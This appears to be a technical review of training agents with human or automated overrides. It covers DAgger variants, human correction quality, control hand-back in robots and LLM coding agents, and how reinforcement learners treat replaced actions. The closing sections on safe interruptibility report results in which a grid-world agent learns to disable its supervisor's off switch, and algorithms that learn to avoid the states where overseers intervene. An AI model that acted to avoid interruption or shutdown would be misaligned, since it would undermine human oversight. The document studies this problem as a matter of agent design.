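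In a racing simulator, Zhang and Cho set the threshold so that the gate flagged about 20% of the initial training examples. Their expert was a program with full knowledge of the simulated traffic. After three rounds, the learner drove the test tracks perfectly without help. With the gate switched on, the expert initially drove 7.1% of the time on empty roads and 10.8% in traffic. Both shares fell as training continued because the learner triggered the gate less often, even though the threshold stayed the same.

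However, a large difference from the expert is not always dangerous. A robot's gripper can take many paths through empty air, but a slight error matters when it is closing around an object. Agreement with the expert can also be a coincidence. Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, therefore added a measure of the learner's doubt. They trained several networks on the same task and let the learner act only if

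‖ā − a*‖² ≤ τ and σ² ≤ χ

Here ā is the average of the networks' proposed actions, a* is the expert's action, and σ² is the variance of the proposals. The networks tend to agree in states similar to the training data and disagree elsewhere. The expert labels every visited state, so the gate affects only which states the run reaches. In *CubeDAgger* (2025), which uses this rule as its baseline, the expert supplies an action at every time step, so a takeover does not have to wait for a person to react.

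Menda and colleagues tested each rule separately by training a learner to balance a pendulum. They adjusted the two thresholds so that both rules let the learner act in the same share of all possible states. The doubt rule mostly let the learner act near states that already had labels. The learner would carry the pendulum to the edge of the familiar region, and the expert would take over and show what to do beyond it. The discrepancy rule let the learner act in scattered states where it happened to agree with the expert, many of them dangerous. It rarely let the learner leave the expert's usual path, so the new data were not much more informative than ordinary recordings. In a harder simulated task, teaching a two-legged robot to run, the doubt rule also produced better learners for the same loss in the joint performance of learner and expert.

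Doubt can miss danger in familiar places. Some tasks have bottlenecks, such as threading a ring over a peg, where the state is familiar but the margin for error is small. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, combined novelty, again measured by disagreement between networks, with a separate estimate of risk:

Risk(s,a) = 1 − Q(s,a)

where Q estimates the probability that the robot will eventually complete the task by itself, discounted for delay. The robot requests help if either novelty or risk exceeds its limit.

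A person using ThriftyDAgger sets a budget instead of choosing these limits directly. With a budget of 1%, the method places each limit so that only 1% of the states the robot has visited so far exceed it. The robot regains control only when its proposed action is close to the human's and its estimated risk is below the median for its earlier states. This condition is deliberately stricter than the one for requesting help, which makes takeovers longer and less frequent.

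On a simulated ring-and-peg task, ThriftyDAgger's novelty gate triggered on 1.15% of steps and its risk gate on 0.79%. The trained robot succeeded in 73 of 100 runs without help, compared with 57 for HG-DAgger and 24 each for SafeDAgger and cloning with a similar number of extra labels. Removing either gate lowered ThriftyDAgger's successes to 49. But it also collected an average of 43.6 human actions per successful training episode, compared with 20.3 for HG-DAgger. Better timing may explain only part of its lead, since the policy also had more corrections to learn from.

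### Which steps enter the training data

Suppose a robot acts alone for 40 steps, a person takes over for steps 41 to 50, and the robot then acts alone until step 100. DAgger would store all 100 states, each with the expert's action, but HG-DAgger stores only the ten takeover steps. ThriftyDAgger also trains the policy on only those ten and uses the other 90 only for its risk estimate.

The ten stored steps cover the recovery. Step 41 is the state in which the person took over, and steps 42 to 50 are post-override states paired with the person's actions. The steps before 41, where the robot may have been going wrong for some time, have no labels. Neither do the steps after 50, when the robot has to continue from wherever the person left it. If it goes wrong at step 60 and the person takes over at step 65, steps 51 to 64 remain unlabelled.

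Storing only the override steps works even less well when overrides are brief. If an overseer replaces ten single actions spread across the run, the data contain ten states in which the agent was about to do something unacceptable, but none of the states immediately after an override. Training on these data can teach the agent to propose better actions and so avoid some overrides, but it gives the agent no examples of how to continue after one. To cover the states after an override, a developer needs expert labels for the steps that follow each one.

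Kelly and colleagues found that, after five rounds of human corrections, a driving policy still performed poorly in situations close to ones it handled well. They recorded the learner's doubt at each human takeover and used the later values to set a threshold. They then started the trained policy in similar traffic situations, some with doubt below the threshold and some above. The policy had about 12 times as many collisions per metre and left the road about 20 times as often when started above the threshold as when started below it.

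Some methods also learn from the steps when nobody intervened. Expert Intervention Learning (Spencer et al., 2020) treats a person's choice not to intervene as evidence that the robot's state and action were good enough, and a takeover as evidence that they were not. Both become constraints on the learner's estimate of future cost, which must be below a limit when the person stayed out and above it when the person was about to step in. The person's actions during a takeover serve as ordinary expert labels.

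Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, note that most interactive methods ignore the information in steps where the person doesn't intervene. They modeled when a person intervenes, so that the policy could learn from both takeovers and their absence, and trained policies from a handful of interventions.

Another approach is to keep all the steps but give them different weights. Intervention Weighted Regression, introduced in *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (2020), gives more weight to the parts of a run that a human controlled than to those the policy controlled. If takeovers make up 10% of the steps and receive half the total weight, for example, each takeover step counts nine times as much as any other. People tend to step in at bottlenecks, so the weighting is meant to teach the policy to get through them. Policies trained on these data outperformed policies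 trained on an equal amount of complete human demonstrations.

Sirius, a system for robots that keep learning while they work, also adjusts weights around a takeover. *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes it as treating takeovers both as corrections and as evidence of how much the human trusts the robot. Sirius gives less weight to the steps just before a takeover because they led the person to step in.

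On a step where nobody intervened, the only recorded action is the robot's own. If the person let a mediocre action pass or didn't notice it, training the robot to copy that action reinforces it. Giving the step a lower weight limits this harm but doesn't provide a better action to copy.

### Corrections for language-model agents

A language-model agent chooses each action based on its state, which is the history of its run: the task, its earlier messages and commands, and the results. An override can therefore remain in the state for the rest of the run, even if a later command reverses its effect on the files.

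Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, applied DAgger to agents that fix bugs in real software projects. The students were Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the teacher was a 30-billion-parameter coding model. A random draw decided whether the teacher's or the student's action ran on each turn, but the teacher labelled every visited state. Li and colleagues discarded runs that ended without a valid patch and trained the students on the remaining labels, over five rounds of 512 runs each.

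In the test, the students worked alone on 466 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports with tests that check each fix. One comparison method trained the student to copy the teacher's successful runs. Another was on-policy distillation, in which the student acts alone during training and learns from the probability the teacher assigns to its choices. GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, used only the test results as a reward.

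| Training method | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| GRPO | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Cloning | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Student starts, teacher finishes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| DAgger, turn by turn | 27.3% | 29.8% |

DAgger beat the strongest of the four baselines by 3.9 points (about 18 tasks) with the smaller model and 3.6 points (about 17 tasks) with the larger one. Chance could explain much of a gap that size, but DAgger came first at both model sizes and on a separate set of 100 tasks. It also led when the 4B students were trained on equal numbers of samples, so extra data alone doesn't explain its lead. In that comparison, DAgger eventually reached 26% on a 100-task subset of the benchmark, while cloning peaked at 20% and then slipped to 19%. With only 3,000 samples, DAgger was already at 20% and on-policy distillation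 at 13%. Li and colleagues attribute this early lead to the teacher's turns, which kept weak students from spending whole runs in unproductive states.

Another test checked whether the 4B students' predictions still matched the teacher's in states the students had reached on their own. Each student ran on 100 tasks, and the test measured the reverse KL divergence between its predictions and the teacher's, which is large when the student favours words to which the teacher assigns low probability. For the cloned student, the divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10 early in training, then rose to about 0.126. For the DAgger student, it stayed near 0.10, ending roughly 20% below the cloned student's. Covariate shift would produce this rise if further training on the teacher's runs changed which states the cloned student reached without teaching it how to act in them. But the divergence measures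 only how much the two models' predictions differ in the student's states, not how unusual those states are.

The teacher took 100% of the turns in the first round, 80% in the second and 60% in each of the last three. At 60%, the student has only about a 1% chance of taking all of any given five turns in a row, yet at test time it took every turn. The original theory requires the teacher's average share of turns to approach zero. This schedule doesn't meet that condition, so the evidence for this version is experimental. The schedule does give the student many labelled examples of continuing after someone else has acted, but the teacher's turns are random, whereas a monitor would intervene in response to particular mistakes.

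In *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) switched models once per run. The student starts the task, and at a random point within the first 30 turns a stronger expert model takes over and finishes it. The expert receives the student's history in the expert's own format and isn't told that another model wrote it. In one run, the student spent 29 turns failing to find a bug, and the expert then found it, wrote a fix and tested it.

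Lauffer and colleagues trained only on runs whose final patch passed the tests. They kept the student's turns as context but did not train the student to copy them. They also removed runs with obvious loops, such as the same command three times in a row, because some of these runs still passed the tests.

A 32-billion-parameter student trained on 2,000 complete expert runs solved 34.4% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. With a similar total of 961 corrected runs and 961 complete expert runs, it solved 39.0%, or 23 more tasks, a relative gain of 13%. The relative gain for a 7-billion-parameter student was 14%. With 961 corrected runs and 2,000 expert runs, the 32-billion-parameter student solved 40.0%, compared with 36.0% for 3,000 expert runs. The mixture did better than either type of run alone, so states from the expert's own runs were still useful.

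The results also show that copying steps just because they occurred in a run that passed the final test can hurt the student. When the 32B student also learned from its own turns before the switch, its score fell from 40.0% to 31.8%, close to the 31.2% it had before any of this training. Keeping the repetitive runs lowered the score to 36.4%. For the 7B student, tested on a different version of the benchmark, copying its own turns made no difference, but keeping the repetitive runs lowered its score from 17% to 11%. Robot steps that a supervisor let pass may likewise be bad examples to copy.

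Lauffer and colleagues also measured the shift in the states themselves. They generated 50 runs per model on each of ten tasks and used another language model to convert the history at each turn into a vector. They then compared the expert's vectors with those of students that had already trained on the expert's recordings. The distance between the two dipped slightly until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30 and then continued to grow. This suggests that late switches should give more useful corrections, but the evidence is weak. Students trained on switches in turns 0–6, 7–15 and 16–30 solved 31.0%, 32.4% and 32.6% of the tasks, a difference of only eight tasks between the earliest and latest groups.

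Both studies tested the trained students without an overseer. The gains show that corrections help an agent deal with states that its own mistakes create. A test with the overseer switched on would be needed to show whether corrections also help the agent continue after a real override at deployment.

### How the states change again as the learner improves

The training data cover only the kinds of override that happened during training. If a human steered a car back into its lane during training, the data include the states that follow such steering. If the overseer in deployment brakes hard instead, the car may stop in moving traffic, a state that none of the human's corrections produced. A stricter monitor can have a similar effect even if it triggers the same fallback action as in training, because it intervenes in different states.

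Even if the overseer stays the same, each round of training changes the learner, which changes where overrides occur and what follows them. DAgger adds each round's data to the data from earlier rounds, so the training set mixes data from all the learners so far. After ten rounds of equal size, only a tenth of the data comes from the latest round.

The imbalance is worse when a method stores only takeover steps. Suppose takeovers produce 2,000 labels in the first round and the number halves each round as the learner improves. After five rounds, only 125 of the 3,875 labels, about 3%, come from the latest round. Kelly and colleagues encountered a mild form of this. They had planned on 2,000 new labels per round but collected fewer in the last because the learner was avoiding unsafe states without help. Fewer overrides are a sign of progress, but they leave the developer with few recent examples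 of what happens after an override.

The budget in ThriftyDAgger partly avoids this because it sets the limits relative to the states the robot has visited. As the robot improves, the limits can tighten so that it keeps asking for help at about the same rate, but people then spend time on increasingly minor problems. ThriftyDAgger suggests that the budget could be larger during training than at deployment.

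For language-model agents, the student's half of an old run gradually becomes outdated during training, because the student would no longer take the turns that led up to the switch. Lauffer and colleagues note this problem and propose generating new corrected runs in several rounds or continuously during training.

Help can also hide how much the learner has improved. If a reliable automatic controller takes over early in every difficult situation, nobody finds out whether the learner could now manage alone, and the data contain few of its own attempts. Lin and colleagues addressed this problem in robots trained with reinforcement learning. At intervals, their system makes the robot act for a stretch of steps without automatic help, although a human can still stop it. The robot passes if it makes enough progress along a demonstrated path without straying too far from it. Several passes in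 a row lengthen the next unassisted stretch, and a safety failure shortens it.

Across five manipulation tasks, the robots averaged a success rate of 89.7%, compared with 83.7% for the best alternatives, and humans intervened at a rate of 0.77%. The system also learned when to use each of two kinds of automatic assistance, so these results do not show how much the unassisted stretches contributed.

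## How good are human corrections, and what happens when control is handed back?

Many of the methods in the previous section treat a person's correction as the right action for the state the robot was in. HG-DAgger, for example, trains the robot to copy everything the person does while in control. That is reasonable if the person is an expert with good controls. But people often take over mid-movement, when the robot is already close to failure, and their controls may allow only some of the movements they want to make.

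### How often a correction beats the robot's own action

*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) studied eight people familiar with controlling robots remotely. Each participant supervised a simulated arm while it learned three tasks. They watched two camera views and could take over with a SpaceMouse, a hand controller that moved the gripper and opened or closed it. The 24 runs contain about 200,000 steps, including about 40,000 with a human in control.

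To judge the corrections, Teegavarapu and colleagues trained a separate reference agent for each task. Its value function, Q*(s,a), estimates the future reward if the reference agent takes over after action a in state s. The only reward comes at success, and each step of delay multiplies it by a factor γ, so the value of an action that leads to success in n steps is proportional to γ^n. With γ = 0.99, the value is 0.82 for success in 20 steps and 0.74 for success in 30. A correction counted as better if the human's action had a higher Q* than the robot's.

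By this measure, the human's action was better in 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, depending on the participant, so the lowest rate was only slightly above half.

Whole takeovers also seemed mixed in quality. Teegavarapu and colleagues estimated how many steps closer to success each takeover brought the robot, then divided by the number of steps the takeover lasted. A 20-step takeover that moves the robot from 50 steps away to 40 scores 0.5, and an ideal one scores 1. About 83% of takeovers scored below 1, and 30.1% left the robot further from success.

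Another measure is the time to success after the human's action divided by the time to success after the best action. This ratio averaged 3.16 for corrections and 1.91 for ordinary human demonstrations. The ratio depends on both how good the action is and where in the task it happens. An action that wastes ten steps has a ratio of 3 when success is five steps away, but only 1.2 when it is fifty steps away. Some of the gap could therefore come from corrections happening at different points in the task than demonstrations.

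The 51.8–69.9% range is also limited because it counts trivial differences the same as serious ones and relies on a learned value function. If the reference agent always grasps an object from the left, its value function may underrate a person who starts a good grasp from the right. Teegavarapu and colleagues found signs of such differences between the participants' corrections and the strategies the robots eventually learned. The figures therefore show that corrections are unreliable as exact actions to copy, but some of the actions rated worse may have been sensible.

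People usually took over after the robot's progress had stalled or reversed. Its individual actions just before a takeover were about as good, relative to the best available, as at other times. This may partly reflect the study's protocol, in which participants intervened when they judged that the robot was failing or making too little progress. Stalled progress was still a fairly weak predictor of interventions. On held-out data, a rule based on it caught 61% of interventions, but only 17.5% of its alarms matched one. A rule based on the quality of single actions caught 45%, and 11% of its alarms were correct.

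If people wait for progress to stall, more of the steps that led to the problem go unlabelled in HG-DAgger's data.

### What imperfect corrections do to training

Copying corrections works best when the corrections are good. In simulation, Teegavarapu and colleagues replaced the human with agents of four skill levels. When the corrector always succeeded, HG-DAgger, which copies the corrections, was competitive with the other methods. With weaker correctors, it fell behind their own method, Q-OIL, whose lead was largest when the corrections were worst.

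Q-OIL is a form of reinforcement learning that treats a correction as a suggestion worth exploring. It adds a small bonus b to the reward for each step the human controlled, but keeps two value estimates. One, Q_task, learns from the task reward alone. The other guides the policy and learns towards the target

r + b + γ Q_task(s′,a′)

where r is the task reward and a′ is the policy's next action in the next state s′. Because the future term comes from Q_task, the bonus stays with the correction. With a single estimate, the bonus would also raise the value of the steps before the takeover, so the robot could learn to get into trouble in order to be corrected.

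On a real two-armed robot, Q-OIL put a bottle into a backpack's side pocket in 50% of 30 trials, while the same method without the bonus never did. On a pouring task, Q-OIL succeeded in 70% of ten trials and the other method in 30% of ten. The two methods were meant to differ only in the bonus, but they also received different corrections during training, with 17 takeovers for Q-OIL on the backpack task and 36 for the other method.

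Imperfect corrections can still be more useful than additional demonstrations. In *I3L*, Ai, Luey and colleagues (2026) trained robots on the same starting data plus either 100 more demonstrations or 100 runs with corrections. On two real single-arm tasks, hanging a mug and inserting a peg, the robots trained with corrections succeeded in 23 of 25 trials each, while those trained with extra demonstrations succeeded in 17 and 12. Across all eight tasks, corrections raised the success rate by an average of 68.3 percentage points and demonstrations by 32.7. The corrections came from states where the robot had struggled, which may matter more than whether each movement was ideal.

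Ai and colleagues also compared HG-DAgger with three other ways of learning from corrections, including Sirius, and HG-DAgger performed best. The comparison was simulated, and a motion-planning program supplied the corrective movements while a person only decided when they started and stopped. The result therefore supports copying good corrections but doesn't test what happens when the movements are clumsy.

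Operators can differ widely in skill. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), a study with up to 96 robots, six operators each attempted every task 20 times by remote control. Average success ranged from 72% to 91% depending on the task. When packing a phone into its box, one operator succeeded 5 times and two others succeeded 19 times each. The operators controlled the robots throughout each task, so these figures don't directly measure corrections, but they are a reason not to assume that whoever takes over is an expert.

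### The jump at takeover

A takeover can create an unfamiliar state before the operator has tried to correct anything. Suppose a robot hand is gripping a drill while the operator's hand is relaxed and open. If the system immediately starts copying the operator's hand position, the robot opens its hand and drops the drill. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) call this a "gesture jump" in *Hand-in-the-Loop*.

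Their remedy is to copy changes in the operator's hand since takeover. If v(t) describes the position of a fingertip relative to the wrist, the system tries to satisfy

v_robot(t) − v_robot(t₀) ≈ v_human(t) − v_human(t₀)

where t₀ is the moment of takeover, after adjusting for the different sizes of the two hands. As long as the operator keeps still, the robot's hand does too.

Li and colleagues tested this while a robot held either a drill or a small bread clip, with 30 takeovers per method for each object. With the clip, directly copying the operator's position changed the hand command by an average of 0.0438 at takeover, compared with 0.000068 for the relative method, a reduction of 99.8%. With the drill, the change fell from 0.0275 to 0.000265. Direct copying often made the robot drop the object or release the drill's trigger, while the relative method kept a stable grasp in nearly every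 trial. Each trial began with a stable grasp, which is good evidence that the switch itself caused the failures.

Another test in the paper compared the two methods when operators were in control from the start and had to pick up and place small parts. They needed one retry in ten trials with the relative method and eight with direct control. Because no takeover occurred, this result shows only how well the controls work once an operator has control. In a separate experiment, an hour of correction data improved policies more than an hour of new demonstrations. All the corrections were made with the relative method, so the experiment doesn't show whether jumps in the data would have made the trained policies worse.

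Other systems try to align the person and robot before the switch. The controls in I3L include two small motorised arms that follow the policy's commands, so an operator who grabs them is already in roughly the right position. *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training* (2026) describes a system that shows the operator's pose beside the robot's, then blends from the robot's last hand command to the operator's over two seconds. The operator can also rewind the robot by up to five seconds before taking over, so that the correction starts before the error has grown. During the blend, the robot executes a mixture of the two commands, but the system records the operator's command as the training label. The label therefore excludes the old command, but it isn't the action that produced the next recorded state.

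*Compliant Residual DAgger* (2025) avoids a full handover of control by letting a person add small corrections while the policy keeps running. A policy trained this way did better than one trained on full takeovers. The control hardware also matters. In *Human-Robot Copilot for Data-Efficient Imitation Learning* (2026), operators starting from the same policy collected corrections faster with a paired control arm than with a keyboard or virtual-reality controller.

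### Learning from the first moments of a takeover

Even without a jump, operators need time to adjust. In *ROVE* (2026), operators controlled a humanoid robot through motion capture. They tried to match the robot's pose before taking over, and a filter smoothed the switch, but skilled operators still hesitated or pulled the hand back at first. The paper calls this the adaptation stage and separates it from the recovery that follows.

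Copying everything the operators did made HG-DAgger worse than the policy trained only on demonstrations, both at wiping a whiteboard and at putting bread into a toaster, and the robot often moved hesitantly. *ROVE* instead learns a value function from the mixed data and uses it to favour actions that lead to progress. Over three rounds, its success rate rose from 45% to 80% on the whiteboard and from 56.7% to 86.7% on the toaster.

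HG-DAgger used the same robot episodes as ROVE, so different recordings can't explain its poor result. But ROVE also learned from the robot's unassisted steps and from videos of people, and it used a different training method. Testing HG-DAgger without the adaptation stage would have shown how much of its poor result came from hesitation.

ROVE's value function treats a takeover as a failure and applies a large penalty at the end of the adaptation stage. Moving the penalty to the start of the takeover makes the hesitant actions in that stage look like part of a successful recovery. With everything else equal, this change lowered success on the whiteboard task from 65% to 50%, a difference of only three trials out of 20. The paper also lists a 30-point drop from its default of 80%, but half of that drop came from a longer planning horizon in the value estimate.

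The fleet study removes some of these moments from training. Its policy predicts blocks of 30 actions, or one second of movement, and is trained only on blocks in which a human supplied every action. This excludes blocks that start less than a second before hand-back, because they include some of the robot's own actions. The study also discards the first few blocks of each takeover to limit the influence of hesitation and sudden adjustments. A two-second takeover in the middle of a run has 60 steps but only 31 possible blocks, even before the first few are removed.

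A further filter skips examples on which the policy's prediction error is unusually high. Inspection had found a high-error tail of about 5–10% of the examples. *Learning from Fleet Experience* acknowledges that a high error doesn't prove the human was wrong, since the correction could also contain something the policy most needs to learn.

With this procedure, average success across five tasks rose from 36.3% to 81.0%. The study reports no comparison without the filters, so their contribution is unknown. Even with the filters, corrections from a single robot lowered success from 15.8% to 0.8% when plugging in a phone charger, and from 63.3% to 1.7% when assembling a stool. With corrections from four robots, success was 59.2% on the charger and 80.0% on the stool. The study suggests that the policy may have overfitted to one robot's surroundings and one operator's habits. However, more robots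 also provided more data, so the comparison can't separate the effect of more varied data from the effect of more data.

### The state the policy gets back

When an operator hands back control, the policy resumes from the state the operator left. The gripper may be at an angle the policy never uses, or the next step may be half done. *RoboRecover* found that states one policy struggles with can be manageable for another, so a position that looks fine to the operator may be a bad one for the policy to resume from.

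*When, Where, and What to Correct* (2026) gives some indirect evidence that the states during human corrections differ from the robot-controlled states just before them. One classifier learned to recognise the correction states, and another learned to recognise the pre-correction states. On ten new runs without human help, the correction classifier never triggered, while the pre-correction classifier triggered in all ten. The robot kept reaching the kind of state where people step in, but apparently not the kind that their corrections produce.

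A system can choose the state in which it hands back control. In *Body and Soul* (2026), a vision-language model takes over when a robot's policy goes wrong. Before returning control, it positions the robot so that the target is visible and within reach, keeps hold of any object in the hand and repeats the instruction for the current part of the task. It then checks whether the policy is making progress. In one episode, the policy kept delivering a knife when the task called for a peeler. The model moved the gripper to the peeler, and the policy completed the task from there. This is one example, with no comparison to a less careful hand-back.

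The policy may also have a plan left over from before the takeover. In I3L, the policy makes a new plan from the corrected state when the operator hands back control.

*AutoIntervene* (Tang and Zhi, 2026) automates both the switch from policy to operator and the switch back. It compares the current camera images and the policy's next proposed actions with recordings of successful runs. While the policy is in control, the system searches only recordings from around the same stage of the task. While the operator is in control, the system searches all of them, because the operator may have moved the task forward.

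Takeover and hand-back have separate limits, based on scores from six expert demonstrations kept out of training. The operator takes over if the image-match score falls in the range of the lowest 5% of expert scores or below, or if the action difference falls in the range of the highest 5% or above. The corresponding cut-offs for hand-back are 30%, a stricter standard. Either decision must hold for two checks in a row, so that control doesn't switch back and forth too quickly.

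Tang and Zhi tested how AutoIntervene switches control between the policy and the operator on a box-opening task. They moved the box by 5 cm in ten runs, so that the robot missed its grasp, and left it in place in another ten. AutoIntervene made every necessary switch and no unnecessary ones. A version that ignored the policy's proposed actions still caught 90% of the failures, but only 56% of its hand-backs were valid, because the scene could look familiar again while the policy was still about to do the wrong thing. An earlier method based on the difference between the policy's and operator's actions never returned control, because the two continued to disagree during the recovery. The ablation is useful evidence about what a hand-back check needs, though it covers only one task and one kind of disturbance.

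A separate experiment used AutoIntervene to collect training data for seven tasks. After two rounds, average success was 80.0%, compared with 68.6% when people chose when to take control and when to hand it back, and 56.0% after ten additional full demonstrations per task. Recorded operator control averaged 123 seconds per task with AutoIntervene, 180 seconds when people chose the switches, and about 466 seconds for the extra demonstrations. AutoIntervene's total was about 74% less than that of the demonstrations.

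That figure counts only the time when an operator was moving the robot and the recording was kept. It leaves out the time the robot acted alone and the time an operator waited to take over, so it overstates the saving in total working time. Tang and Zhi think people hand back control too late, adding steps the policy could already handle. But the experiment automated takeover and hand-back together, so either could explain the advantage over manual switching. The success rates come from robots working without help, so they don't measure how well the trained policies continue after a hand-back.

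## What does a reinforcement learner conclude when its actions are replaced?

In imitation learning, an override often gives the agent a better action to copy. A reinforcement learner receives only a reward and a new state, which its algorithm has to credit to an action. After an override, that could be either the action the agent proposed or the one that was executed. Developers have to choose which one to record in the training data, and their choice affects whether the agent learns what happens with the overseer intervening or without it.

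### Recording the proposed or the executed action

Suppose a forklift can advance, wait or reverse. Advancing would eventually earn 10 points, waiting 7 and reversing 2, but the overseer replaces half of all advances with a reverse. If the record the forklift learns from contains proposed actions, the average outcome of "advance" is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6, so the forklift learns to wait. If the record contains executed actions, the replaced advances count as reverses, so "advance" keeps its value of 10 and the forklift keeps proposing it. Waiting is the better choice only while the overseer is present, since without replacements every advance earns 10.

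Published advice conflicts on whether a learner should train on the proposed action or the executed one. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends training the critic, the part of a learner that estimates values, on the executed action, because otherwise it credits outcomes to actions that never happened. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) bases the choice on the algorithm. On-policy algorithms, which learn from actions drawn from their current policy, must store the proposed action. Off-policy algorithms, which can learn from actions that came from elsewhere, may store either, and storing the executed action treats the safety filter as an expert.

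The on-policy requirement comes from the way these algorithms update a policy. A policy-gradient method adjusts the policy's parameters θ in the direction given by the average of

A(s,a) ∇_θ log π_θ(a|s)

where A(s,a), the advantage, measures how much better action a turned out than the policy's average in state s. This average points towards a better policy only if the recorded actions came from π. Executed actions come from the executed policy E. In the forklift example from the first section, the agent's own policy never reversed in the state where the overseer made it reverse. Its probability of reversing was 0, and the logarithm of 0 is undefined.

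Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used on-policy algorithm, has the same difficulty. It weights each step by the new policy's probability for the recorded action divided by the old policy's, which here would mean dividing by zero. If the record contains the agent's proposed action instead, this ratio is well defined, and the reward reflects whatever the overseer did. *FAITH* (2026), a method for training agents under a learned safety filter, calculates PPO's ratios from proposed actions and takes the rewards from filtered runs.

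Krasowski and colleagues compared four ways to record actions while training a simulated quadrotor to hold a position. They stored the proposed action, the proposed action with a penalty for each override, the executed action, or a combination of the last two. Storing the proposed action with a penalty gave the highest reward, whether the overseer replaced unsafe actions with random safe ones or projected them to the nearest safe one. Storing the executed action, alone or in the combination, helped with projection but lowered the reward with replacement. These results are averages over three off-policy algorithms and two versions of PPO, so they don't show whether PPO caused the lower rewards.

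### How the next action changes what the agent learns

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, gave this situation a formal model, the modified-action Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, rewards, transition probabilities and a discount factor γ. Langlois and Everitt added one more element,

P_A(a|π,s)

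which is the probability that a is the executed action in state s when the agent's policy is π. The executed policy E is an example. The model also allows P_A to depend on what the policy would do in other states, as when a supervisor tests a policy in simulation before letting it act.

They analysed three algorithms that keep a table of values Q(s,a). All three record the executed action a, and after each step they move its value towards a target at learning rate α:

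Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [target − Q(s,a)]

The targets differ only in the next action, a′:

- Q-learning uses r + γ max_a′ Q(s′,a′), the value of the best action in the next state.
- Virtual Sarsa uses r + γ Q(s′,a′), with a′ drawn from the agent's own policy π.
- Empirical Sarsa uses r + γ Q(s′,a′), with a′ the action actually executed next, which follows P_A.

The reward r and next state s′ always result from the executed action. Q-learning's target then uses the value of the best action in s′, while Virtual Sarsa's uses the value of the action the agent chooses there, even if the overseer would block that action. P_A appears in neither target, so Langlois and Everitt proved that both algorithms converge to the optimal values for the same world without an overseer. The proof requires every action to keep occurring in every state. For Virtual Sarsa, it also requires the policy to gradually settle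 on the actions with the highest values.

Empirical Sarsa's target includes the overrides. Suppose the best action in the next state is worth 10, but half the time the overseer replaces it with one worth 2. With r = 0 and γ = 0.9, Q-learning's target is 9, as is Virtual Sarsa's once its policy has settled. Empirical Sarsa's target averages 0.9 × (10 + 2)/2 = 5.4. If another route is worth 7, Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa still lead the agent to the state where the overseer intervenes, while Empirical Sarsa leads it to take the other route.

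Even so, when Empirical Sarsa is in the overseen state, it proposes the action worth 10. Its table gives the value of each action once executed, so it accounts for future overrides but not for a possible override of its current action. Langlois and Everitt also constructed a case in which this mismatch leaves no stable solution, because every policy the agent could adopt produces values that favour a different one. Their convergence proof for Empirical Sarsa therefore applies only when a solution exists.

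Virtual Sarsa is on-policy but can record executed actions, because it updates a table of values and doesn't require the policy's probability for the recorded action. It shows that being on-policy doesn't determine whether an algorithm takes overrides into account. More generally, algorithms that directly maximise the total reward they receive can favour policies that avoid overrides.

### Safe interruptibility

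An earlier paper on interruptions, *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016), describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so the robot earns nothing. A robot that counts these interruptions as part of the task has more reason to stay indoors, even though its designers consider the outdoor work more important.

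Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if interruptions during training don't stop it from learning to act optimally on the assumption that nobody will interrupt it again. In a state s, an interruption happens with probability θ_t I(s), where I(s) is the intended probability and θ_t rises towards 1 over time. Starting from the states the interrupted agent reaches, the value of its own policy must approach the best possible value. Both values are measured from the same states, so an agent can meet the definition even if interruptions keep leaving it in bad ones.

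The factor θ_t is there because the agent has to explore. If an overseer always blocked an action, the agent would never see what that action does. Proposing random actions now and then wouldn't solve this, because the overseer could replace those too. One of the schedules that Orseau and Armstrong proved sufficient is

θ = 1 − c′/√n

where n is the number of visits to the state and c′ is a constant between 0 and 1. With c′ = 1, 10% of intended interruptions fail to happen on the 100th visit and 1% on the 10,000th. That may be acceptable for a robot in the rain, but a shield that must block every collision can't follow such a schedule, so the guarantee doesn't cover it.

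Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that standard Sarsa, whose target uses the executed next action, is not. Their counterexample has two states and γ = 0.5. The agent can stay in the first state and earn 0.9 points per step, worth 1.8 after discounting, or move to the second and earn 1 point per step, worth 2. Interruptions happen only in the second state, where they force an action that earns nothing. If they happen at least half the time, moving is worth at most 1.75, so Sarsa learns to stay. Q-learning still learns to move and earns less. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if the next action in its target comes from its own policy. This change defines Virtual Sarsa. Langlois and Everitt extended the Q-learning result to overrides that depend on the agent's whole policy.

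### The off switch and the whisky

An agent that ignores overrides won't try to prevent them, but it also won't protect itself from damage that changes its actions. Langlois and Everitt tested this in two small grid worlds, with 15 training runs per algorithm in each. In Off-Switch, a supervisor may stop the agent on its way to a goal, unless the agent first presses a button that disables the off switch. In Whisky-Gold, the agent can collect a small reward by drinking whisky on its path. Afterwards, the environment replaces the agent's chosen action 90% of the time with a random one, which usually doesn't bring it closer to the goal.

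| Algorithm | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |

A designer would want "no" in both columns, but none of the three algorithms achieved it. None of them distinguishes the supervisor from the whisky, because each appears as a difference between the action the policy chose and the action that followed. Virtual Sarsa gave the least consistent result, with individual runs switching back and forth late in training between disabling the off switch and leaving it alone. Langlois and Everitt attribute this to a fixed learning rate.

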